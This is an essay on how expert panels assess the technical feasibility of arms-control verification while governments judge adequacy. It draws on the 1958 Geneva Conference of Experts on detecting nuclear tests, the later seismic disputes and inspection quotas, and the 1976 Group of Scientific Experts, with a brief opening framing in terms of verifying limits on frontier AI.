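# Expert panels that assess verification options and leave political choices to governments

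## What verification panels are asked, and what governments decide

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether the parties to an agreement are complying with it. Before or during treaty talks, governments sometimes convene a group of experts to ask whether such evidence could be obtained, what instruments and inspectors would find, how often they would miss a violation, and what the effort would cost. The governments themselves decide whether the verification available is good enough for them to sign. They have convened such groups on nuclear tests, notably at the 1958 Geneva Conference of Experts, and on biological weapons.

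A government that agreed to limit frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, would want to know whether it could detect a rival training a forbidden model in a data centre that looks like any other from outside. Specialists can study the chance of detection, but governments must decide how high that chance has to be before they accept limits of their own.

### Four steps, and which of them experts can assess in advance

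The US Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) lists five components of a verification regime. One is the treaty's language, which defines what counts as a violation. The other four are government actions: collecting data, interpreting them, judging whether the other party has complied, and responding.

Monitoring, the technical part of verification, consists of collecting and interpreting information. Satellites, radars and electronic surveillance collect it from outside the other country, and inspections collect it inside. Analysts then sort the images and signals, compare sources and try to resolve contradictions, though some remain. The Congressional Research Service calls judging compliance "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", because treaty texts are often unclear and the data uncertain, so political leaders must decide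 whether an ambiguous activity matters. They may respond by requesting an explanation, changing their own country's forces or, at the extreme, withdrawing from the treaty. *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions* (Ifft, 2014) similarly treats whether anyone can detect illegal activity as a rather technical question, and who decides that it is illegal and what to do about it as largely political ones.

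Experts can say most in advance about collecting and interpreting, because they can test instruments before any treaty exists. *The politics of verification* (1985), a chapter by Allan Krass for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains the calculation for underground nuclear explosions. A seismograph's chance of detecting an explosion depends on the ratio of signal to background noise. The noise level is known, and the signal weakens with distance in a known way. Seismologists can therefore calculate the chance of detection for one station at any distance, then combine the chances for many stations to find the probability that a test of a given yield would escape the whole network. The same calculation gives the detection threshold, which is the smallest violation that a system finds with a stated probability.

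Experts can assess a verification method only against a defined violation. A network that reliably detects large explosions may miss small ones, so someone has to tell the experts what the treaty would forbid, or they have to assume it. Some governments have used this as an argument against early expert work. In 1981 the Soviet delegate Viktor Issraelyan told the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva that states could work out verification in detail only after they had agreed on the scope of a ban. *The politics of nuclear disarmament verification* (2024), a European Leadership Network commentary, reports that the same objection has come up at the United Nations over nuclear disarmament. It replies that the preparatory work has to come early because states that rely on nuclear weapons will not give them up unless they can verify that others are doing the same.

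Interpretation can also become political when it could lead to an accusation. In 1987 US agencies had to decide whether the Soviet Union had broken the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits underground tests to 150 kilotons. The answer depended on a correction for the different geology of the American and Soviet test sites. If analysts set the correction too low, Soviet explosions looked bigger than they were. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, recalled from his time as the State Department's technical lead on testing that the agencies split three to three. President Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation, and his successor reversed the finding in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site. Hafemeister thought the process had been distorted to relieve pressure for a complete test ban. This is one participant's recollection, and the later measurements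 supported his department's position. But even without his explanation of motives, six agencies had examined the same question and divided evenly.

### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

Experts assess technical feasibility, which is whether a method can detect a stated violation, at what level, with what error and at what cost. Governments decide adequacy, which is whether the achievable level of detection is good enough to accept an agreement. Frank Blackaby, then SIPRI's director, made much the same distinction in his preface to Krass (1985), *Verification*, and added that disputes about verification often conceal disputes about whether arms control is desirable at all. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can separate the two questions so cleanly, but governments have set up panels that rely on the distinction.

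US officials have twice tried to define adequate verification. President Nixon used the phrase "adequately verifiable" in his instructions to the delegation at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union, and in 1977 Congress wrote "adequate verification" into law. Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty met the standard if US intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk, or affected the strategic balance, in time for the United States to respond effectively. Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, defended the second SALT treaty on this basis, describing a "double bind" for the Soviet Union. He argued that cheating small enough to stay hidden would gain the Soviets too little to be worth the political risk, and that cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time.

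The Reagan administration replaced the term "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, explained the new term to senators considering the INF Treaty, the 1987 US–Soviet agreement to eliminate intermediate-range missiles. Under his definition, reproduced in *Senate Executive Report 111-6* (2010), if the other side went beyond the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States should be able to detect it "in time to respond effectively" and so deny the other side "the benefit of the violation".

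This is very close to the old standard. SIPRI's chapter first took "effective" to promise something stricter, then concluded that changing the word had not changed the problem. Nitze's later definition supports that conclusion because it keeps the same three conditions: military significance, timely detection and an effective response.

Nitze showed how the standard works in a speech of 15 December 1987, which survives in a file released as the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988). He conceded that the Soviet Union might hide a missile somewhere on its territory. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, offered any hope of ruling this out, and Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have that right in America. But he argued that nobody could test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without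 being detected, and that missiles without tests, crews or bases would not be a militarily significant force. He therefore judged that the treaty met the standard. His view that a hidden missile would not matter much was a judgment about war and deterrence, which someone else could reject while accepting the technical finding that a missile could stay hidden.

Senator Jesse Helms disputed both parts. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reports Helms's claim that classified defence intelligence allowed for up to 300 more Soviet missiles than the 650 declared. Nitze answered that agency estimates varied and that the Soviet figures generally fell within their range.

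Whether a small violation matters depends on what a person thinks a treaty is for. Krass's chapter describes people who care only about violations that could shift the military balance, and others who see a treaty as a contract and want every breach detected, however minor, as a test of good faith. Detecting every breach requires more sensitive monitoring, which produces more false alarms, where the system reports innocent events as possible violations. Secretary of State James Baker moved toward the second view in 1992, when he told senators that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

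A 1980s proposal to end the production of nuclear explosives shows how difficult it is to decide what counts as adequate verification. Frank von Hippel and Barbara Levi, who wrote it, would have considered the ban adequately verifiable if monitors had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production equal to more than ten per cent of the US stockpile over ten years, or one per cent a year. SIPRI calculated that this was enough material for at least 1,000 weapons. Brown said that a president who called that adequate would quite likely end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

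### The arithmetic of detection and false alarms

An invented example shows what experts can hand over and where their work stops. Suppose a treaty bans underground explosions, and a monitoring network has a probability *p* of catching any single explosion of a certain size. The chance of missing one is 1 − *p*. If detections are independent, the chance of missing all of *k* explosions is (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of catching at least one is

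1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The expected number of false alarms is the number of innocent events multiplied by the false-alarm rate. Suppose there are 2,000 small earthquakes and mine blasts a year, and the operators can choose between two settings. All the figures in the table are made up.

| | Cautious setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a single explosion | 30% | 60% |
| Chance of catching at least one of three | 66% | 94% |
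| Chance of catching at least one of five | 83% | 99% |
| False-alarm rate per innocent event | 0.5% | 2% |
| Expected false alarms a year | 10 | 40 |

Repeated tests make a cheater much easier to catch, but only if the chance of detecting each one is independent of the others. A cheater who finds a way to muffle one explosion will muffle the next in the same way. If the 30 per cent reflects doubt about whether the muffling works, the chance of catching anything stays at 30 per cent however many tests follow. In a year with one real violation, the cautious setting produces on average 0.3 true alarms and 10 false ones, so only about 3 alarms in 100 are real. The sensitive setting catches twice as many violations, but only about 1.5 in 100 of its alarms are real.

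Two governments can accept every number in the table and still disagree about whether to sign. Suppose Country A's generals believe that a rival would need five tests to develop a useful warhead and would find exposure humiliating. They advise signing because the chance of detecting at least one of the five tests is 83 per cent. Country B's generals believe that the rival would need only one test, which would be detected 30 per cent of the time. They could raise that to 60 per cent only by accepting some 40 false alarms a year, each of which could lead to an accusation or a demand to send inspectors, so they advise against signing. A larger panel of seismologists would not resolve this disagreement.

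Krass put the same choice in terms of deterrence. A government may insist on a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation, or it may assume that a 30 per cent chance is enough to deter one. According to SIPRI's chapter, there is "no objective answer" as to which is right. The choice depends on how hostile the parties are and what a successful violation would lead to.

Whether verification is adequate also depends on what would happen without a treaty. During the SALT II hearings, a senator asked Brown whether his wife would be content to hear that he had been "adequately faithful". Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reasoned similarly in 2010 about New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. It acknowledged that the treaty provided for fewer inspections than its predecessor and no permanent monitoring post at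 Russia's Votkinsk missile plant. But the earlier treaty had expired, so the committee saw a choice between the new regime and none, and it concluded that New START was effectively verifiable.

### How panels differ

Panels differ in who appoints their members. A government-appointed expert can bring official data and knows what their government will accept, but may also be under instructions from it. An expert serving in a personal capacity is freer to report an unwelcome result, though governments can more easily ignore it.

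The mandate that sets up a panel defines what the panel may and may not assess. In 1991 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention created a group of government experts to examine possible verification measures "from a scientific and technical standpoint" (founding decision, quoted in Revill, Borrie and Lennane, *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?*, 2022). Experts with such a mandate can report what a measure could detect, but they are not asked whether the result would justify a treaty.

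Under a consensus rule, a panel publishes its report only if no member objects. Governments with experts on the panel will find it hard to disown the findings later, but any member can veto any sentence, and the easiest way to avoid a veto is to make the wording vaguer. Without the rule, a panel can publish a precise finding alongside a dissent, and each government can then cite whichever it prefers.

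Who receives the report affects what happens next. The biological weapons experts reported to the states that had appointed them, and those states then decided whether to negotiate. A panel can also inform a single country's decision. In 1992 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence assessed how well the United States could monitor START, which New START later replaced. It gave its findings to the Foreign Relations Committee and the full Senate, which had to vote on the treaty.

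Governments negotiate these features before they appoint anyone. In 2024, a committee of the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on a possible group of scientific and technical experts on nuclear disarmament verification. The European Leadership Network noted that, at the end of that year, states had not yet agreed on the group's merits, objectives or mandate.

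## The 1958 Geneva Conference of Experts on detecting nuclear tests

In July and August 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. Their governments had argued that spring about whether such a meeting should come before or after political talks.

American negotiators had held since 1946 that an arms agreement was worthless without adequate controls, while Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the weapons first. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Barth describes how both sides looked for a small first step out of this impasse and settled on the issue of nuclear testing. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty, adds that the Soviet delegation made some concessions in London in 1957, accepting control posts on Soviet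 territory and a British suggestion that technical groups study how to monitor a ban.

On 31 March 1958 the Supreme Soviet announced that the USSR would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The Soviets had just finished a large series of tests, and the Americans were weeks away from starting one. President Eisenhower dismissed the announcement as a "gimmick", but on 8 April he proposed a meeting of technical experts. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused. He argued that ending tests was a political problem, which experts could not solve, and that technical talks were a way of delaying. Eisenhower wrote to him again on 28 April, calling such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Khrushchev accepted the proposal on 9 May.

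According to Richards and Zavales, the two governments read Eisenhower's sentence differently. Soviet officials took it to mean that a treaty was coming and the experts would settle the practical details. American officials meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible. The Soviet reading plausibly explains Khrushchev's change of mind, since it meant he had conceded very little. It also fits what his delegation did in Geneva. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account written for the CIA, Scoville reports that the Soviets spent the first two days trying to get the West to agree in advance that a successful conference would end testing. The Western side refused. The Soviets asked for a day's delay, which Scoville thought was to get instructions, and then gave way.

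Early in 1958, before the conference, Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, set up a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe, with members from the weapons laboratories, the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA. The panel judged that a practical system could detect Soviet and Chinese tests except for some small underground ones, according to the summary in the State Department's *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*. Killian assured the White House in a covering letter, described in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, that the panel had considered only technical feasibility and what each side would lose technically. But Richards and Zavales report that the panel also found that a ban would have large political advantages, although no diplomat or political scientist sat on it.

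### The delegations and their instructions

The West sent a single team, with members from the United States, Britain, France and Canada. It faced four delegations, from the USSR, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania, though Scoville thought the last three only presented papers the Soviets had written for them. James Fisk chaired the Western team, and his two American colleagues were Robert Bacher and Ernest Lawrence. Barth describes Fisk as neutral on a test ban, Bacher as a moderate supporter and Lawrence as an opponent. Lawrence fell ill and left midway. The State Department sent three fairly junior observers, while the Soviet delegation, led by the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

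John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, told reporters on 10 June that the scientists had complete authority to treat detection as a technical matter. "I do not anticipate that there will be any need for political guidance," he said. But he privately gave some guidance to Fisk, who would lead the technical talks. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from their meeting before the conference records Dulles saying that the system need not be technically perfect, and that one which made cheating an unacceptable risk for the Soviet Union might be adequate. According to another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, Dulles also said that Washington would choose the members from allied countries, but that they would serve as individual experts, not as representatives of their governments.

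The Soviet scientists seem to have worked under closer supervision. When the Western team proposed using aircraft to collect radioactive debris, the Soviets insisted that ground samplers were enough. They then delayed agreement for several weeks, apparently while waiting for word from Moscow. Scoville believed they feared spying. Under the eventual compromise, each country would fly its own aircraft over its own territory, on routes fixed in advance, with foreign observers on board.

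### Telling a small explosion from an earthquake

The experts found most kinds of test fairly easy to detect. An explosion in the air sends out a pressure wave, a radio pulse and radioactive debris. They agreed that, with enough listening posts, the pressure wave alone would be enough to locate a one-kiloton explosion (equivalent to a thousand tons of TNT) at altitudes of up to 30 kilometres or more. Sound carries even further in the sea, where instruments can pick up a small explosion 10,000 kilometres away. Neither side had any measurements to offer for tests at very high altitude. The delegations argued over the wording about these tests from ten one Saturday morning until after eight that evening. The next working day the Western side gave up its position, and the final text leaned towards satellites without recommending any method.

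Underground tests were the difficult case. If the device is deep enough, the debris stays in the rock and only seismic waves escape. Earthquakes produce seismic waves too, and about ten a day worldwide produce waves as large as those from a small nuclear test.

The experts relied on one sign to tell explosions from earthquakes, the direction in which the ground first moved. This first motion comes from the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave, which travels through rock much as sound travels through air. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing in some directions and pulling in others, so the ground at some stations should first move down. A clear downward first motion would therefore rule out an explosion. The experts agreed that at least five stations had to receive a signal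 strong enough to show the direction.

This criterion could show that an event was an earthquake, but it could not prove that a government had conducted a test. An accused government could always reply that the event had been an earthquake, so Scoville concluded that nobody could identify a deep explosion with certainty, even a large one, without visiting the site. The Western experts also pointed out that switching a few wires in a seismograph would make an upward motion look like a downward one, so they rejected a Soviet proposal to rely on existing seismic stations, many of which the suspect country would run.

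The experts had measurements from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, the American Rainier test of September 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons. The Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected Rainier only up to 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres, based on a recording from Alaska. But the Alaskan instrument had recorded many other signals of about the same size over 24 hours, so nobody could have identified the explosion without knowing when to look.

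### The system the experts agreed on

The size of the network depended on how small a test it had to detect. The Soviets wanted a system that could detect tests as small as one kiloton, but proposed only 100 to 110 posts, spaced to detect atmospheric tests. Two American physicists, Richard Latter and Harold Brown, calculated that identifying 90 per cent of one-kiloton events would take about 650 posts. Fedorov indicated that the USSR would never accept that many. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, then suggested designing for five kilotons instead. The West calculated that this would take 160 to 170 posts, while the Soviets calculated 130. The Soviets accepted the Western figure shortly before the conference ended.

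The UN circulated the agreed conclusions as the *Report of the Conference of Experts* (1958). Scoville sets out the main figures.

| Feature | Agreed figure |
|---|---|
| Land posts | 160 to 170, about 60 of them on islands |
| Ships | about 10 |
| Distance between posts | about 1,000 km in earthquake zones, about 1,700 km in quiet continental areas, 2,000 to 3,500 km in quiet ocean areas |
| Staff | about 30 specialists a post, plus support staff |
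| Identified at five kilotons | 90 per cent or more of seismic events |
| Identified at one kiloton | a small percentage of underground events |
| Left unidentified | 20 to 100 events a year equivalent to five kilotons or more |

Between 15 and 20 of the posts would have stood on Soviet soil, which Scoville counted as a major political concession.

The experts concluded that it was technically feasible to set up "a workable and effective control system", within the limits they had listed. This is mostly a technical finding, but calling the system "effective" goes beyond feasibility. They also agreed that the system would discourage violations, which depends on how much a government fears being caught. The five-kiloton level came from a bargain over the number of posts, and nobody at the conference had shown that a secret four-kiloton test would be harmless.

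### Hardtack and the big hole

The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to open treaty negotiations on 31 October and to suspend American tests for a year from that date if the Soviets did not resume theirs. All three nuclear powers then hurried through another round of tests. The American series, Operation Hardtack II, included several underground explosions, which gave seismologists their first chance to check the Geneva figures. Barth counts seven underground tests, five of which produced useful seismic signals, while Richards and Zavales count eight, two of which produced data good enough to judge the system.

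On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin that the results were bad. He said the agreed network would identify 90 per cent of events at about 20 kilotons, rather than at five. First motions had proved harder to read because the signal had to be three times as strong as the background noise, not twice as strong as the experts had assumed. Explosions of a given size also apparently shook the ground less than Rainier had suggested, so analysts would have to search for them among smaller earthquakes, which are far more common.

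Carl Romney, a seismologist for the US Air Force, told Congress that this raised the number of earthquakes expected to be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. The conference had expected 20 to 100 a year. Romney estimated 700 to 3,000, of which 100 to 500 would be in the USSR and China.

A more serious problem emerged within weeks. Physicists at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, had been studying how to hide an underground test at the suggestion of Edward Teller, the most prominent scientific opponent of a ban. Albert Latter of RAND presented a method called decoupling, in which the bomb is set off in the middle of a very large cavity. Normally an explosion crushes the rock around it and drives a strong wave outward. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls is low enough for the rock to spring back without permanent damage, and a much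 weaker wave escapes. Latter calculated that decoupling could shrink the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a 300-kiloton explosion would look like a one-kiloton one.

Killian appointed a Panel on Seismic Improvement under Lloyd Berkner to study these problems. It reported in March 1959 and was less pessimistic than Latter, putting the likely reduction at about tenfold, depending on the rock. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* also identifies the weak point of the Geneva system, which relied mainly on a single phenomenon, the first motion of the P-wave. The panel proposed putting 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten and adding unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones. It estimated that with those stations the network could identify 98 per cent of one-kiloton events.

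Later trials supported the theory of decoupling but cast doubt on its practical use. Chemical explosions in cavities in 1960 showed a reduction in the seismic signal, though by a factor of less than 300. In 1962 American engineers planned a $3.2 million cavity for a nuclear shot of only 100 tons. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to dig, even though they were not trying to keep the project secret.

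### The working groups of 1959

The negotiators sent the technical problems back to scientists. Technical Working Group I met in the summer of 1959 and dealt with tests at high altitude and in space. Technical Working Group II met in November and December to deal with the new seismic data, and its experts disagreed along national lines.

The American and Soviet scientists began by disagreeing about what they were there to discuss. The Americans were supposed to update the 1958 estimates, under terms of reference that senior policymakers and Fisk had drawn up a few days earlier. Fedorov treated the 1958 report as binding and the new data as mere "views". His experts then criticized the Americans for using the Benioff, a standard seismograph that did not match the specification in the 1958 report. Fisk replied that no existing seismograph matched it, including the Soviet ones.

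The sharpest quarrel was over how to fit a line through a handful of points. The seismic magnitude *M* of an explosion rises with its yield *Y* in kilotons, and each side had a formula:

American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*

Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The two formulas nearly agree at 20 kilotons, where they give magnitudes of 4.95 and 5.07. At one kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2, a difference of about half a unit that changes how many earthquakes an analyst has to sort through. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year exceeded the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans raised that estimate to 25,000, while the Soviets lowered it to 7,400 and then, in their final report, to 3,000.

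The difference came largely from which readings each side used. Seismic waves fade roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from an explosion, because a layer in the upper mantle bends them away, and grow stronger again further out. The Soviets left out readings from this "shadow zone", arguing that these made explosions look weaker than they were, and also left out the smaller explosions. The Americans used every point, and the statistician John Tukey accused his Soviet counterpart of distorting the numbers. A competent seismologist could have made either choice, but Barth observes that nobody on either side made the one that hurt his own government's case.

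Bethe, who wanted a test ban, presented the theory of decoupling alongside Latter, who did not. Bethe recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned", because the theory implied that Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale. One Soviet expert suggested that a large cavity might strengthen the signal rather than weaken it. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviets eventually conceded that the theory was valid but said that nobody had shown it would work in practice. Barth, however, writes that the dispute ended without agreement.

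The group also failed to agree on when a suspicious event should lead to an inspection. The idea that experts could settle this came from the West. A May 1959 draft in the State Department's *Telegram Supnu 433 From Geneva* would have had them recommend the technical criteria that data must meet before inspectors could set out. In the working group, the Soviets wanted inspections only where the signals showed positive signs of an explosion. The Western experts replied that no such signs existed. The Soviets said the Western experts' own proposals would open most recorded earthquakes to inspection. The group could not issue a joint statement. It attached four annexes to a record of its proceedings, one with some agreed technical improvements and one for each delegation's views.

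### From earthquakes to a quota of inspections

The inspection dispute was over unidentified events, any of which might be a nuclear explosion. The 1958 experts put these at a tenth of events at five kilotons and above, or between 20 and 100 a year, which implies that they assumed 200 to 1,000 such events worldwide each year. The West wanted inspectors to visit the site of every unidentified event. The Soviets wanted a control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. The conference did not settle the disagreement.

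On Romney's estimate, inspecting every unidentified event would have meant hundreds of visits a year to the USSR and China, which was out of the question. Officials in Washington instead began to consider what signal strength the treaty should use as its threshold and how many inspections to demand. Both questions are on a January 1960 agenda in the State Department's *Tabs A and B to Memorandum of Conversation*. On 11 February the United States proposed to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which American experts equated with about 20 kilotons, and to inspect 30 per cent of the unidentified events. It expected this to mean about 20 inspections a year in the USSR, which implies about 67 unidentified events there.

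If inspectors chose their sites at random, they would have had a 30 per cent chance of visiting the site of a hidden test. The chance of proving that a test had taken place was lower, because they would have had to search the area for fresh mine shafts and signs of traffic, and perhaps drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. The American planners thought that 30 per cent would deter cheating, but seismologists could not tell them whether it would. The Soviets had insisted since 1959 that the number of inspections was a political matter. In March 1960 the Soviets accepted the magnitude threshold but not the quota, and by 1961 they were offering three inspections a year, while the Americans proposed 20.

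Early estimates, extrapolated from the earthquake records of 1932 and 1936, put the number of shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 in the USSR at about 100 a year. In 1962, American researchers used better records to lower the estimate to about 40, of which the monitoring system would leave only 10 to 15 unidentified. Late that year, the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, indicated that 8 to 10 inspections might be enough, but Khrushchev offered two or three.

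| | Unidentified events a year | Inspections the US wanted in the USSR | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | 20–100 worldwide (5 kilotons and above) | all suspicious events | case by case, with a veto |
| Early 1959 | 700–3,000 worldwide, 100–500 of them in the USSR and China | all suspicious events | a number set on political grounds |
| February 1960 | about 67 in the USSR (magnitude 4.75 and above) | about 20 | no quota |
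| Winter 1962–63 | 10–15 in the USSR (magnitude 4.75 and above) | 8–10 | 2–3 |

Three inspections among 10 to 15 unidentified events is a rate of 20 to 30 per cent, close to the rate Washington had proposed in 1960. Eight to ten inspections would have covered more than half. This comparison makes the Soviet offer look somewhat more generous than it was, because by 1962 the United States wanted to ban underground tests of every size, and inspectors would also have had to consider smaller events. The USSR had about 170 shallow earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.0. Even so, the two governments were now five to eight visits a year apart, and seismic measurements could not determine which number they should agree on.

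There were also honest reasons for wanting more visits. In December 1961 the Americans fired a three-kiloton device in a salt dome in New Mexico. The estimated location was so far off that the explosion lay outside the 200 square kilometres that inspectors could have searched under a rule the Soviets had proposed. The explosion was about 350 metres deep, but analysts placed it at 130 kilometres, a depth at which they would have classed it as an earthquake.

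### The treaty of 1963

By then the informal halt in testing had collapsed. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 with its largest series ever, and the Geneva negotiations ended in January 1962 without a communiqué. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed two drafts, one for a comprehensive ban with inspections and one for a partial ban that excluded underground tests and needed no control system. The Soviets rejected both. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, the two sides tried again and discussed replacing some of the inspections with sealed automatic seismic stations ("black boxes"). The United States thought seven in the USSR might be enough, but the Soviets would agree to only three.

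On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a partial ban. The Americans tried one last time in Moscow to negotiate a comprehensive ban. Frank Press, the only seismologist in their delegation, asked to meet Soviet seismologists and was told that none were available. Within days the negotiators turned to the West's 1962 draft of a partial ban, and ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It has no verification provisions, because each country expected to detect violations with its own instruments. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

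### Overconfident experts or unwilling governments

Critics said from the start that the 1958 experts had claimed more than they knew, and on the evidence available that year the criticism is fair. The experts had designed a worldwide network based on one small explosion and one method of interpreting it. Teller complained that they had not discussed deliberate evasion. Four months later the Americans were withdrawing the central number.

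Later research showed that the retreat of 1959 was the bigger mistake. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the USSR and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, but by the early 1970s seismologists had found that the number was about zero. He had also estimated 20,000 earthquakes a year above magnitude 4 worldwide, while the modern figure is about 7,500. American experts took magnitude 4.75 to mean about 20 kilotons, but it corresponds to about 10 at the Nevada test site and only 2.5 at the main Soviet one, where the rock transmits the signal better. Richards and Zavales estimate that the unbuilt network of 170 posts would have monitored the world down to magnitude 3, about ten times better than the goal Washington had set.

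The 1958 experts were roughly right in their conclusion, but the method they relied on, first motion, proved very unreliable because background noise often hides the start of the wave. Seismologists instead learned to tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing P-waves with the slower waves that spread along the Earth's surface. For a P-wave of the same size, an earthquake typically produces surface waves several times larger than an explosion does. The Berkner panel had listed surface waves among its options in 1959, but seismologists established the method only in the years after 1963. They had the money because the failure in Geneva had persuaded the Pentagon to increase its funding for seismology more than thirtyfold. Governments did not set up a standing international group of seismic experts until 1976.

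The other reading is that governments used technical doubt to settle a political matter. The best evidence for this is the split along national lines in 1959, and each side accused the other of it. Robert Gilpin, an American political scientist writing in 1962, accused Soviet experts of making specious arguments, while Soviet diplomats accused the Americans of using one-sided material to undermine confidence in the control system. Barth, who worked from the verbatim records, found no sign that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments and no instruction telling the Americans to disagree. He concludes that the data were uncertain enough for the two sides to interpret them differently in good faith. That seems right about the scientists, because Bethe's support for the decoupling theory is hard to explain otherwise.

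The technical news in 1962 was mostly good, and estimates of the number of unidentified events fell sharply, but a comprehensive ban came no closer. Paul Nitze, then at the Pentagon, led a panel which found that the proposed system could detect explosions down to about 1.5 to 3 kilotons in volcanic rock. He objected that the Soviets could still learn most of what they needed from tests too small to detect. Better seismographs would have answered only part of this objection, because it also concerned the military value of small tests. Richards and Zavales judge that by the spring of 1963 Congress would not have supported a comprehensive ban even if Khrushchev and Kennedy had agreed on a number of inspections.

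## The Group of Scientific Experts, 1976 to 1996, and attempts to repeat it

The 1963 treaty left underground nuclear tests legal, and governments at the Geneva disarmament conference were still discussing a complete ban in July 1976, when they set up the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts. The group, made up mostly of seismologists, was to work out how countries could pool their seismic records to look for secret explosions. It met for twenty years, and much of its design went into the monitoring system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Several governments have since tried to create a similar group for nuclear disarmament.

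### Sweden's proposal

Seismologists had come to Geneva for occasional meetings since the 1958 conference. Console (2025), a former Italian member of the Group, recalls in *The GSE Story* that after one of these meetings, in July 1973, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson decided that such meetings would never lead to anything concrete. The two young researchers at Sweden's defence research establishment wanted experts to work together continuously, with a clear mandate from governments.

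In 1976, the governments again set out their political reasons for not reaching agreement, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament* (1976). The Soviet Union would accept a ban only if every nuclear power joined. Canada objected that this would let any nuclear power block a ban by refusing to join. The United States wanted to settle verification first. It insisted on some on-site inspection, and on a way to stop countries from using "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as those for excavation, to develop weapons.

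They also disagreed about what seismologists could do. Sweden said that about 50 sensitive stations, sending their data to an international centre, could detect, locate and identify most explosions of about one kiloton. Britain had concluded that the smallest explosions existing networks could detect, locate and identify were somewhere between 3 and 50 kilotons, even if the tester made no attempt to hide them. The estimates differed partly because Sweden was describing a network that nobody had built. But Britain also doubted that seismologists would soon be able to identify events below magnitude 4.5, and its experts thought that in some circumstances a 50-kiloton explosion could be hidden among them.

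Sweden brought together 16 experts from eight countries for three days that April and then proposed a permanent group. Canada, Japan, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States supported the proposal the same day. The United States did so on the condition that the experts let governments judge whether a seismic system was adequate for verifying a ban.

Other governments suspected a delaying tactic. Nigeria said that a lack of political will, not of scientific information, was blocking a test ban, and asked for a closer link between the group's work and a treaty. East Germany warned that technical activity might create an illusion of progress. Mexico said that such work added to "the smokescreen of technical considerations" around some nuclear powers' unwillingness to stop testing. Sweden replied that political negotiations should start at once, alongside the technical work.

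### A mandate that excluded adequacy

The conference set up the group on 22 July 1976. It asked the experts to specify a worldwide network of stations, chosen from existing and planned ones, and the data to collect, the communication links, the processing centres and the cost. It also asked them to estimate how well the network could detect and identify events.

The conference adopted the American condition almost word for word. The group was not to "assess the adequacy of such a system" for verifying a complete ban. It was to supply factual results so that governments could make that assessment themselves, and its responsibility "would be purely scientific". Under another clause, nominating an expert did not commit a state to the adequacy of the measures. A government could therefore send seismologists for years and still say that the network was not good enough.

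This division made it harder for the experts to draft a chapter in 1977 on the stations that the network still needed, because nobody had told them what the network should be able to detect. Iran had asked the nuclear powers in 1976 for more precise criteria for an acceptable system, but a year later the experts still had none.

Any member of the conference could nominate experts, and so could other UN members it invited. Twelve members and five invited countries took part in the first session in August 1976. Romania was the only Soviet ally among them, but the Soviet Union and most of its other allies joined within two years. The group's chairman sent its third report to the Geneva conference, by then called the Conference on Disarmament (1984). The report lists experts from 30 states. China attended as an observer, and even Mexico sent someone.

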